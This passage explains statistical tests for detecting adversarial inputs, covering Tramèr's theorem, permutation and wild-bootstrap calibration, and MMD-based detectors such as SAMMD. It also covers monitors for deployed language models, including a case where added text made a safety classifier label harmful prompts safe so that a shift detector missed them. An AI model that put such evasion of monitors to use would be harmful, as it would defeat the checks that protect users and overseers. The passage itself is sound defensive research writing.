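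Measuring such rare scores takes many clean inputs. The EPS-AD experiments used 500 natural and 500 adversarial images for each AUC. If none of 500 clean images triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6% (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, if one input in a thousand is an attack and the detector catches every attack, only one alarm in seven would be real. The hundred clean sets per class that Saha and colleagues drew would give an even less precise estimate.

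### Robust detection and robust classification

All these figures are for a fixed attack, but an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an adversarial example that it misses. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every such attempt could be turned into a robust classifier, so building one would be a major achievement.

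Suppose that a detector works for every change of size up to ε. It accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and it either rejects each altered version or labels that correctly too. Tramèr builds a classifier that handles any change of size up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If the detector accepts the image, give the label it assigns.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and give that image's label.

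The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the original clean image, which is within ε/2 of the incoming one. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly, so the classifier's answer is right.

The word "nearly" in the title refers to two limits of the classifier built from a detector. It handles changes only half as large as the detector does, and its search would take far too long to run. Tramèr doubts that the long search time makes robust detection much more plausible, because the construction needs no additional training data and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector can also be built from a robust classifier, although it rejects more clean images.

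Certified defences, which have mathematically proven robustness, closely match this pattern. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at ε = 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

Tramèr then examined 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results would imply a classifier much more robust than the best one known. One detector's results implied an accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 under L2 changes of up to 1.45, where the best classifier achieved 30%. Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks.

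A high AUC on fixed attacks does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case, where an image counts as a failure if any altered version within ε gets past the detector with a wrong label. An AUC is usually an average over images that includes only one altered version of each, produced by a particular attack. A detector could therefore recognise every FGSM example and still miss other adversarial examples close by. Tramèr left out detectors with only a single AUC score because it gives no useful bound on worst-case performance.

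The activation experiment on CIFAR-10 included changes of up to 0.3, or about 76/255. Robust detection at that limit would imply robust classification at 38/255. In Tramèr's comparison, the best classifier was right only 44% of the time at 13/255, so the AUC scores are not evidence of robust detection.

The same check works on newer results that include a false-alarm rate. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The combined system is correct on 88.7% of clean images and 99.3% of PGD examples, where rejecting a PGD example counts as correct. If no attack were more effective than PGD, these figures would imply a classifier with about 88% accuracy at ε = 4/255, compared with 79% for the best one that Tramèr cites. This gap is a reason to try other attacks before relying on the detector.

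The theorem requires a decision about each input, so it applies to tests of a single input but not directly to a test that flags a batch of twenty. The bound that Zhang and colleagues prove in *DDAD* does not settle the matter for batches either, because it limits an attacker who lowers total variation but not one who lowers only MMD.

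## Turning a distance into a test with a known false-alarm rate

A working detector needs a threshold to decide whether to flag a set, although an AUC can be computed without one. No single threshold suits every case, because the distance between two clean sets depends on how scattered the class is, on the layer and on the sizes of the sets. A squared energy distance of 0.05 may be normal between two clean sets of one class and very unusual for another.

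The two-sample test described earlier flags a test set when its p-value is at most a significance level α, usually 0.05. If the p-values are valid, the false-alarm rate is at most α.

To compute a p-value, the defender needs to know how the distance varies between clean sets. No simple formula gives this, but the permutation test estimates it from the two sets being compared.

### The permutation test

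Take 100 reference activations and a test set of 20:

1. Compute the distance between the two sets.
2. Pool all 120 activations.
3. Draw 20 of them at random as a new test set, and let the other 100 be the new reference set.
4. Compute the distance between the new sets in exactly the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are K reshuffled distances, for example 999.
6. Count the reshuffled distances that are at least as large as the original one. If there are B of them, the p-value is (B + 1)/(K + 1).

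If 30 of 999 reshuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.031, and the defender flags the set at the 5% level.

If all 120 activations are independent draws from one distribution, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. In that case, the original split is a random split of the pool, like the 999 others, so its distance is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The chance that it is among the largest 50 is therefore 5%. Ties can only lower this chance, because step 6 counts them against an alarm.

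The argument requires only that the activations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the permutation test as a test of exchangeability. The proof holds for any dimension, sample size or distance, and *DOMIC* (2026) notes that it works for any statistic. A poor distance or a badly chosen bandwidth therefore reduces power but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

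### The smallest possible p-value

For very small sets the defender can list every split. The earlier example had the reference set {0, 1} and the test set {3, 4}. Four numbers can be split into two ordered pairs in six ways:

| Split | Squared energy distance | Number of splits |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 5 | 2 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | 1 | 2 |
| {0, 4} and {1, 3} | 1 | 2 |

Each row counts twice because either pair can be the test set. The original split and the same split with the pairs swapped tie for the largest distance, so the p-value is 2/6, or one third. Moving the test set to {30, 31} would not change this. A test with two activations in each set can never give a significant result at the 5% level.

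| Reference set | Test set | Splits | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 19 | 1 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.0099 |

When the sets have different sizes, swapping them does not give a second valid split with the same distance, so a single activation tested against 100 references can reach a p-value of about 0.01. It does so when it is farther from the references than any reference is from the other 100 activations.

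One hundred references and twenty test activations have about 3 × 10²² splits, too many to list, so the defender draws some at random. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the test keeps its level with random draws if the original split is counted as one of them. This is why the formula adds 1 to both B and K. The uncorrected p-value, B/K, can be exactly zero, and *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that most published values from permutation tests are too small by about 1/K. With 100 reshuffles and a level of 5%, using B/K raises the false-alarm rate to 5.9%. With 1,000 reshuffles and a level of 0.01%, the rate is 0.1%, ten times the intended level.

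The reshuffles must also be unrestricted, or restricted in a way that preserves the symmetry that the proof relies on. Some researchers have used only "balanced" reshuffles, in which each new set takes half its members from each original set, but Hemerik and Goeman warn against this. In the example, the four balanced splits all have a distance of 1, so the p-value would be (0 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.2 instead of one third. If the four numbers came from one distribution, {0, 1} and {3, 4} would be the original pairs one time in three, so a test at the 20% level would raise false alarms 33% of the time.

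### What breaks the guarantee

Suppose a user uploads twenty unmanipulated, nearly identical photographs of one dog. Their activations almost coincide, whereas the reference activations vary across the whole class. Reshuffling scatters the twenty between the two sets, so hardly any reshuffled test set is as compact as the original. The p-value will be close to its minimum, and the test will flag a clean set because it in effect counts one observation as twenty.

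Gao and colleagues point out that adversarial examples can depend on one another too. An attacker may make several versions of one image, or may attack the classifier's training images. In the second case, the altered images depend on one another through the classifier, which learned from all the original images.

To measure this dependence, they used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based score that in theory is zero only when the variables are independent. One collection contained FGSM versions of CIFAR-10 training images, and the other contained four Square Attack versions of each held-out image. They drew two separate subsets of 500 images from a collection, computed the HSIC between them, and averaged over 100 repetitions. Natural images scored 2.19 on the paper's scale. Scores rose from 2.22 at ε = 6/255 to 2.48 at ε = 20/255 for the FGSM images, and from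 2.21 to 2.50 for the Square Attack images.

These increases of up to 14% are weak evidence of dependence. HSIC compares the subsets pair by pair, and because the subsets are drawn at random from such a large collection, two versions of one image would form a pair in only about one repetition in 25. The estimator also gives independent images a positive score, which grows as the images become less alike under the kernel. Larger perturbations may have raised the scores by making the images less alike.

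More direct evidence comes from applying the test to two subsets of the same adversarial collection, where ordinary MMD with a tuned bandwidth rejected the null hypothesis more than 5% of the time. This error doesn't matter to a defender with a clean reference set, because flagging adversarial inputs is correct whether or not they depend on one another. The harmful dependence for that defender is among clean inputs, as with the dog photographs.

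Using training images as the reference set causes another problem. Their activations can cluster more tightly than those of new clean images, so even an honest user's images may follow a different distribution from the reference set. Held-out images avoid this.

Tuning the kernel on the same data that the test uses also breaks the symmetry, because the kernel then suits the original split better than the reshuffled ones. If a defender tried twenty kernels with independent results and kept the smallest p-value, the test would flag 64% of clean sets at the 0.05 level. Real kernels give correlated results, so the false-alarm rate would rise less. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting both sets, tuning on one part and testing on the other, though this leaves fewer activations for the test. The defender can also repeat the tuning for every reshuffle. The median heuristic preserves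 the symmetry if it uses the pooled set, which is the same for every split.

When the defender pools all classes, a day of mostly dog photographs can also cause a false alarm. Reshuffling only within each predicted class prevents this. If 15 of the 20 test inputs are predicted to be dogs, every reshuffled test set also has 15 predicted dogs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends such restricted permutations for grouped data. Another version moves whole blocks between the sets, for example all photographs of one dog. For this, the defender needs a reference set made of similar blocks and must know which inputs belong together.

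Knowledge that the inputs are exchangeable has to come from how they were collected. *DOMIC* proves that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single sample, so inputs that pass a check for dependence may still be dependent.

### The wild bootstrap

For data with an order, such as audio or a stream of queries, Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, offer a different way to set the threshold. Reshuffling destroys the links between neighbouring observations, which makes false alarms too frequent. The wild bootstrap leaves every observation in place and gives it a random weight. Neighbours receive similar weights, so the simulated distances reflect the dependence between them. The weights follow

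W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · ε_t

where W₀ and each ε_t are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. (Here ε_t is random noise, not the perturbation limit.) Two weights that are s steps apart have a correlation of e^(−s/l), so l controls how far the dependence reaches.

The defender draws one series of weights for the reference set and another for the test set, and subtracts each series' mean. With the resulting weights w_i and v_j, the simulated value is

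(1/m²) Σ w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ v_i v_j k(y_i, y_j) − (2/mn) Σ w_i v_j k(x_i, y_j)

This is the biased estimate of MMD² with a weight on every activation. The defender recalculates it many times with new weights and flags the test set if its actual MMD² exceeds 95% of the weighted values.

Unlike the permutation test, this method has no exact guarantee for small sets. Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that its false-alarm rate approaches the target as the samples grow, provided that dependence fades quickly with distance in the sequence and the two samples are independent of each other. The parameter l must also grow with the sample size, but more slowly.

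Gao and colleagues adopted this method and found that it brought the rejection rate on their dependent collections back to normal. On clean images, their full test had false-alarm rates of 5.3% for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 4.9% for Tiny-ImageNet.

But the setting they used, l = 0.2, makes the explanation doubtful. Neighbouring weights then have a correlation of e^(−5), or 0.007, so they are practically independent and can hardly reproduce any dependence. The test sets were also random subsets, in which versions of one image need not be neighbours. Some other difference between the two procedures probably brought the rate down. The researchers tried eight values of l from 0.1 to 20 and chose 0.2 because it gave a false-alarm rate closest to 5% on natural images, so they were in effect calibrating the test on clean data.

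### Calibration on clean batches

A defender with plenty of clean data can calibrate the threshold directly by measuring the distances between many pairs of clean batches and taking the 95th percentile. This requires no suspicious inputs, so the defender can compute the threshold before deploying the system. The threshold also accounts for dependence among inputs within a batch if the clean batches have the same dependence as real traffic.

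*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) uses this approach to protect language models offered over the internet. In a model-extraction attack, someone sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. Each query may look harmless, so the detector tests whether a window of 1,500 queries differs from past traffic. It detects a change in what people ask rather than manipulated inputs.

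A separate language model turns each query into an embedding. The detector's kernel is the average of Gaussian kernels at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the median bandwidth. The detector scores a window of queries by its average squared MMD from 20 batches of benign queries. The threshold is the 95th percentile of squared MMD between pairs of benign batches.

Across fourteen combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector flagged every window made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows with 10% attack queries and 59.0% of those with 5%. Its false-alarm rate was 0.3%, although the threshold was meant to allow 5%.

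The likely reason is that the score averages 20 comparisons, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. For large independent batches, averaging over 20 references reduces the standard deviation of a clean window's score to about 54% of a single comparison's. If the scores were normally distributed, the threshold would lie 3.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.64, and about 0.1% of clean windows would exceed it. The threshold is therefore higher than intended, and the detector probably misses some diluted attacks that a properly calibrated threshold would catch. In a test on five of the combinations, lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5% attack queries from 74.4% to 83.6%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 1.6%.

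Calibration also depends on the reference data being clean. Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the benign pool and recomputed the threshold. These are the percentages of windows flagged:

| Attack queries in the reference pool | Clean windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
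| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

In the last two rows, the detector treats a mixture of benign and attack queries as normal. It misses windows with the same mixture and flags most clean windows. An attacker who can add queries to the reference pool could therefore hide later attacks and cause many false alarms.

### A nearest-neighbour test for unequal samples

Permutation, the wild bootstrap and clean-batch calibration all require many repeated calculations. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a statistic whose mean and variance under reshuffling have exact formulas. It counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour in the pooled sample is also a reference point. With n₁ reference points out of n in total, the expected count under the null hypothesis is

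n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1)

With 100 reference points and 20 test points from the same distribution, the expected number of reference points whose nearest neighbour is another reference point is 83.2. If the test points lie far from the reference points, this count rises to 100. The test subtracts the expected count from the observed count, divides by the standard deviation and computes the p-value from a normal distribution.

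On embeddings of scientific abstracts, some written by people and some by GPT-4, the false-alarm rate from this p-value departed from 5%. Reshuffling the labels brought it close to 5%. Zakharov and colleagues mention dependence between data points as one possible cause of poor calibration, but reshuffling would not have corrected for that. The formulas for the mean and variance are exact, so the normal approximation is the more likely cause here.

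Their main application is detecting hallucinations, which are statements by a language model that its source text does not support. The reference set contains the model's internal activations (hidden states) for the words of the prompt, and the test set contains those for the response. The AUC ranged from 54% to 78% across two models and three datasets, compared with 53% to 73% for MMD.

In this application the statistic works as a ranking score but not as a test with a known false-alarm rate. A faithful response is a different text from its prompt, so the two distributions may differ even when the response contains no hallucination. Activations for neighbouring words also depend strongly on one another, and extending the theory to such data is an open problem.

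### Repeated tests on a stream

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test, but a monitor like that of Zhou and colleagues runs many, on successive or overlapping windows of queries. After 20 independent tests of clean windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and after 100 it is 99.4%. Overlapping windows give correlated results, so the chance grows more slowly with the number of tests.

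The simplest correction divides α by the number of tests. To keep the total false-alarm risk over 100 windows at 5%, each test needs a level of 0.0005, which takes at least 1,999 reshuffles. A single activation compared with 100 references could never trigger an alarm at that level.

Reusing one reference set causes a separate problem, because the permutation guarantee holds only on average over both reference sets and test sets. For example, a detector might rank single inputs against 100 references at the 5% level, using a score fixed in advance, such as softmax confidence. Its long-run false-alarm rate averages 5% across possible reference sets, but one set in forty gives a rate of 9.9% or more.

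*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) uses whole streams of classifier scores to set a detector's threshold. The classifiers label prompts to a language model as safe or unsafe, and the detector looks for a change in the distribution of their scores. It compares a sliding window of 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For each classifier, Leong ran 50 clean streams, recorded the largest statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. Taking the maximum over a whole stream accounts for both the number of tests and the overlap between windows.

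Each trial had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from a shifted source, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of 800 trials, the alarm came after the change and a matching clean stream raised no alarm. Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the failures were all false or premature alarms. The false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across four classifiers, against a target of 3%. A 97th percentile estimated from only 50 maxima depends on the few largest, which could explain some of this variation.

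Leong also tested a betting method that needs no fixed number of tests. The detector starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each new score T by

1 + λ(T − μ₀)

where μ₀ is the average clean score and λ is a bet chosen before seeing T. If clean scores always have an expected value of μ₀, whatever came before, the game is fair. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to 5%, however long the stream runs. For example, with μ₀ = 0.1 and λ = 1, a score of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.8, so six such scores in a row would raise it from 1 to 34 and trigger an alarm.

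The guarantee requires the true value of μ₀. In simulations with streams of 500 scores, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when μ₀ was known, but between 1.0% and 4.5% when it was estimated from 500 clean scores. The betting method was also slower than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector given the same reference scores, taking 35.7 steps on average to detect a change compared with 27.5.

A third detector applied MMD to the classifiers' penultimate-layer activations and set its threshold with a permutation test. It flagged all 120 shifted windows. Its false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10%, but each was measured on only 30 clean windows, so even the 10% rate, which is three false alarms, is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

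These trials mostly measure whether a detector can detect when harmful prompts have replaced harmless ones. The closest parallel to adversarial images is a smaller experiment with 22 harmful prompts, each with added text that made one classifier label it safe. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector on that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The added text had brought the prompts' scores close to those of harmless prompts, so there was little change to detect, even with a well-calibrated threshold.

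## Why the test failed on pixels and worked on activations

A valid permutation test has the right false-alarm rate on any data, but its power depends on which data it compares. In 2017, MMD tests on raw inputs detected some attacks but missed stronger ones later that year. MMD became useful again when researchers applied it to activations.

### Raw inputs from three datasets

Grosse and colleagues applied their test to raw inputs so that it would not depend on any particular model. Besides MNIST, they used two datasets without images. DREBIN contains 129,013 Android applications, 5,560 of them malicious, described by features that are either present or absent. They reduced the number of features from 545,333 to 955. MicroRNA contains 3,966 serum samples, 1,280 of them from people with breast cancer, and they kept five measurements per sample.

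The experiments used FGSM and JSMA to attack neural networks, and model-specific attacks on two simpler kinds of model. A support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with a flat boundary, and the SVM attack pushes the input across it. A decision tree checks a series of conditions, each on one feature, and the decision tree attack changes the few features needed to send the input to another class.

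They first measured how far manipulated MNIST images lay from the originals, averaging over random sets of 1,000:

| Change to the images | Energy distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| None (training against held-out images) | 130.85 | 0.105 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 157.90 | 0.281 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 213.97 | 0.603 |
| SVM attack, ε = 0.25 | 186.32 | 0.524 |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels | 137.63 | 0.140 |
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel | 130.71 | 0.100 |
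| Mirroring | 135.0 | 0.306 |
| Blurring | 128.52 | 1.021 |
| Subsampling | 102.7 | 2.159 |

The other version of the paper swaps the two column headings, and its labelling is more plausible. Two digits are about 10 apart on average, so sampling error alone should give two clean sets of 1,000 an energy distance D of about 0.14, close to the 0.105 in the right-hand column. The left-hand column would then be MMD multiplied by some factor.

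Both distances rise clearly for FGSM and the SVM attack, which alter most pixels. They barely change for JSMA, and for the decision-tree attack they are slightly lower than for unmodified images.

For the formal test, the researchers used MMD with a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 rounds of resampling and a level of 5%. They repeated each test 200 times on newly drawn sets and counted an attack as detected only if all 200 runs rejected the null hypothesis. This is a strict criterion, since 200 successes in 200 runs imply a power of at least 98.5% with 95% confidence. The smallest sets that met it were:

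| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

On clean data, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, as it should.

Some of these successes were easy. FGSM and the SVM attack turn DREBIN's zeros and ones into fractions, which a defender could spot without a statistical test, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. The FGSM perturbation limit on MNIST was also large, at 0.275. The test failed completely only against the decision-tree attack on MNIST, which changes about one pixel in 784.

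### Original class or predicted class

Grosse and colleagues then repeated the test separately for each class, hoping that smaller sets would be enough. They grouped the adversarial examples either by the class the model predicted or by the class of the original input. Each cell below lists the set size needed when grouping by predicted class, then by original class.

| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
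|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (hardest class) | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 10 / 10 | 50 / not detected |
| DREBIN, malicious | 10 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 | 50 / not detected |
| DREBIN, harmless | 10 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 50 |
| MicroRNA, controls | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | not tested | 10 / 50 |
| MicroRNA, cancer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | not tested | 10 / 10 |

Using the predicted class requires smaller sets in five of the 18 cells and never requires larger ones. The paper therefore describes it as more effective, but its plot for FGSM on MNIST shows the opposite. The paper also states that grouping by class helped on MicroRNA only against the decision-tree attack, but in its table the set size for FGSM also fell, from 50 to 10.

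On pixels, comparing by predicted class should work better when an attack changes very little. A three with one altered pixel is almost indistinguishable from other threes, but if the model calls it a seven, the defender compares it with genuine sevens, which look different. The test here mostly detects the wrong label, and it would react the same way to an unaltered three that the model misclassified. The decision tree classified only 67.4% of MNIST images correctly, so a clean batch of its predicted sevens would contain many other digits and could easily trigger a false alarm.

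In activation space this advantage shrinks or disappears, because an attack moves the activation toward those of the predicted class.

### The failed replication

Carlini and Wagner repeated the pixel test on CIFAR-10 with their own, stronger attack and found no detectable difference even with sets of 10,000 images. Gao, Liu and colleagues confirmed the failure on CIFAR-10 with five attacks in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the preprint of their 2021 conference paper.

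A rough calculation suggests that results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ so much because the attack moves MNIST images much further relative to the distance between them. An FGSM change with ε = 0.275 moves an MNIST image by up to 0.275 × 28 = 7.7 in straight-line distance, while two digits are about 10 apart. If the changes to different images were unrelated, the average squared distance between a clean digit and an altered one would rise from about 100 to about 160. Two CIFAR-10 photographs are about 19 apart, and a change with ε = 8/255 moves a photograph by at most 1.7, so the squared distance would rise from about 360 to 363, less than 1%.

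A small adversarial change to an image's pixels barely changes the value of a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth near the typical distance between photographs, and a much smaller bandwidth doesn't help.

Gao and colleagues attribute the failure on pixels to three oversights. First, a Gaussian kernel on pixels weights every part of the image equally, so it measures the similarity of two photographs poorly. Second, earlier researchers had not tuned the kernel's bandwidth. Third, adversarial examples may depend on one another, which can invalidate the permutation test.

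Only the first two can explain missed attacks. Dependence makes a test reject too often, so it would have caused extra detections. Gao and colleagues treat dependence as a question of the test's validity and handle it with the wild bootstrap described earlier.

### A kernel that includes activations

Their replacement is a test called SAMMD, for semantic-aware MMD. It measures the similarity of two images x and y with the kernel

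k(x, y) = [(1 − c) · s(x, y) + c] · q(x, y)

The kernel is ((1 − c)s + c)q, where s is a Gaussian kernel on the two images' penultimate-layer activations, q is a Gaussian kernel on their pixels, and c is between 0 and 1. Suppose c is 0.1 and two images have a pixel similarity of 0.5. If their activations have a similarity of 0.9, the kernel gives (0.81 + 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.455. If the activation similarity is only 0.1, it gives (0.09 + 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.095. The same pixel similarity therefore produces a much smaller kernel value when the classifier represents the images differently.

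The pixel kernel q keeps the test sensitive, in principle, to every difference between the image distributions. Because squared MMD is a sum of average similarities, it splits along with the kernel:

MMD²(k) = (1 − c) · MMD²(s · q) + c · MMD²(q)

Neither term can be negative, and the second is zero only if the two image distributions are identical. A kernel on activations alone can give an MMD of zero even when the images differ, as it would in the earlier example in which altered cats and dogs exchanged activations. With the pixel kernel, the MMD would be positive, but at a limit of 8/255 it might still be far too small to detect.

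### Tuning for power

The kernel has three adjustable numbers: c and the two bandwidths. The classifier itself stays fixed. One might choose the values that give the largest MMD between clean and adversarial images, but a large MMD is of little use if its estimate is also very noisy. Gao and colleagues instead maximise

J = MMD² / σ

where σ measures the noise in the estimate when the two distributions differ. This criterion comes from an approximation for large sets of n images each:

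power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD² / (Cσ) − r / (√n · Cσ) )

As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant r is the rejection threshold for n times the estimated squared MMD, and C accounts for dependence among the adversarial examples. As n grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the ratio of MMD² to σ determines the power when n is large.

For example, suppose one kernel gives an MMD² of 0.02 with σ = 0.4 and another gives 0.01 with σ = 0.1. With n = 500 and C = 1, the first term is 1.1 for the first kernel and 2.2 for the second. The second kernel is the better choice, even though its MMD² is half as large. With 10 or 20 images, the threshold term that J omits matters more, so the kernel with the highest J may not have the highest power. Gao and colleagues also leave C out of the criterion because it is bounded, although it can vary between kernels.

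Tuning and testing on the same images would cause extra false alarms, so Gao and colleagues estimate J on one part of the data, improve the three numbers by gradient steps, and run the test on the other part.

Tuning the kernel and running the test on separate images requires more data. The researchers tuned the kernel on 500 natural and 500 adversarial images, then measured power on 100 random pairs of subsets from the remaining images. They repeated the whole process 20 times. Their main results, for sets of 500, therefore describe a defender who has 1,000 suspicious images, half for tuning and half for testing.

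The defender doesn't need to know the attack in advance, because the tuning can use part of the suspicious batch. But the power figures apply when the tuning and test images come from the same attack. Saha and colleagues needed no adversarial images for their reference sets.

### The choice of layer

To choose a layer, Gao and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and computed the MMD between its outputs on clean and adversarial images at five depths. Among the four convolutional stages, the MMD was largest at the last. It was even larger at the penultimate layer, which averages that stage's outputs over all image positions and has far fewer dimensions.

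This supports using a late layer, though less firmly than it seems, because the size of an MMD depends on the bandwidth and the scale of the activations, and both can change from layer to layer. Comparing the ratio J or the test power itself would have been fairer.

Gao and colleagues' result also comes from a test that pooled images from all classes. An earlier layer might do better if the images were grouped by predicted class, as Su and colleagues' measurements suggested.

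### Results against six attacks

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a limit of ε = 0.0314 (8/255), sets of 500 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, Square Attack and APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. The researchers attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. They compared SAMMD with six existing approaches, all of which work on pixels:

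- MMD-G is the test of Grosse and colleagues, with a fixed Gaussian kernel.
- MMD-O also uses a Gaussian kernel but tunes its bandwidth for power.
- MMD-D learns a neural network that turns pixels into features for the kernel.
- The mean embedding test compares the two sets' average similarity to a few chosen points.
- The smooth characteristic function test makes a similar comparison at a few chosen frequencies.
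- The classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and checks whether it does better than chance on new images.

SAMMD had the highest power against all six attacks. It also did best for ε from 6/255 to 20/255, for different set sizes, with the deeper ResNet-34 in place of ResNet-18, and on the house numbers of SVHN instead of CIFAR-10. Every test detected attacks more easily on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

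The comparison slightly favours SAMMD. On clean SVHN images, SAMMD raised false alarms 5.3% of the time, compared with 1.5% for MMD-G and 1.7% for MMD-O. A test that raises fewer false alarms than it is allowed also catches fewer attacks. This can't explain a gap as large as the one between 10% and 100% power, but it could matter where the power curves are close together.

Two further baselines failed for the opposite reason, raising far more than 5% false alarms on natural images. Both applied MMD to features that other researchers had designed for detecting single adversarial examples. One set describes how many directions an activation's neighbourhood extends in, and the other measures the activation's distance from the class averages, adjusted for spread. Gao and colleagues think these features are sensitive to any perturbation, but sensitivity alone should not raise a permutation test's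 false alarm rate if both sets of images are processed the same way. A difference in how the features were prepared for the two sets is a likelier cause.

A defender may not know which network an attacker used. Gao and colleagues therefore made PGD examples on ResNet-18 and took the activations from ResNet-34, then swapped the networks. SAMMD still detected the adversarial examples in both cases. They attribute this to transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples for one network to mislead another. The two networks have closely related designs and the same training data, so the experiment tests a mild version of the problem.

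The researchers also attacked the test itself. An attacker cannot know the final kernel values if the defender tunes them on the suspicious images after the attack, so the researchers targeted a fixed version of the kernel. When they minimised only the ratio J, 89.08% of the resulting images fooled the classifier. When they also maximised the classifier's loss, 61.34% fooled it, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. SAMMD detected both kinds of image.

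Oddly, fewer images fooled the classifier when fooling it was part of the objective, which suggests that the optimisation was far from finding the best attack. The kernel is also only partly secret, since it has just three unknown numbers. An attacker could try to keep J low for a range of values at once.

### Features or tuning

SAMMD changed both the representation and the tuning, so its success does not show which of them mattered. The preprint has figures for one attack on CIFAR-10 that help to separate the two. They give the power, in per cent, for eight limits from 8/255 to 22/255, of which the four largest appear here:

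| ε | Pixels, fixed bandwidth (MMD-G) | Pixels, tuned bandwidth (MMD-O) | Pixels, learned features (MMD-D) | SAMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 18/255 | 8.1 | 17.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 20/255 | 11.4 | 37.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 22/255 | 16.6 | 63.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all eight | 7.1 | 17.9 | 100 | 100 |

Tuning the bandwidth on pixels helps when the perturbation is large. At the four smaller perturbation limits, however, both Gaussian tests must have averaged a detection rate of about 4%, no better than their false-alarm rate. The attack barely changes any distance between images at these limits, so no choice of bandwidth can help.

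MMD-D, by contrast, reached 100% without using the classifier's activations, so the pixels contain enough evidence of this attack for a network trained on a few hundred adversarial images to learn to extract it. The test needs a representation in which the attack's changes are large relative to the natural variation between images. The classifier's activations already provide one, because the attack must change them to change the prediction.

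Both tests score 100% in this table, so it cannot show whether activations are better than learned features. The conference paper addresses that question by giving MMD-O and MMD-D the same wild bootstrap as SAMMD. SAMMD still had higher power, so its advantage did not come from the bootstrap.

Another variant, SAMMD-G, uses the same activations with a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, which makes it the most direct check on tuning. Gao and colleagues conclude from it that the semantic features are important. They published the result as a curve, without numerical values, so it is hard to quantify what tuning adds.

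The AUC scores of Saha and colleagues also support this. Energy distance has no bandwidth to tune, yet it separated clean from adversarial images well above chance when applied to ten class scores. Activations can therefore reveal ordinary attacks without tuning.

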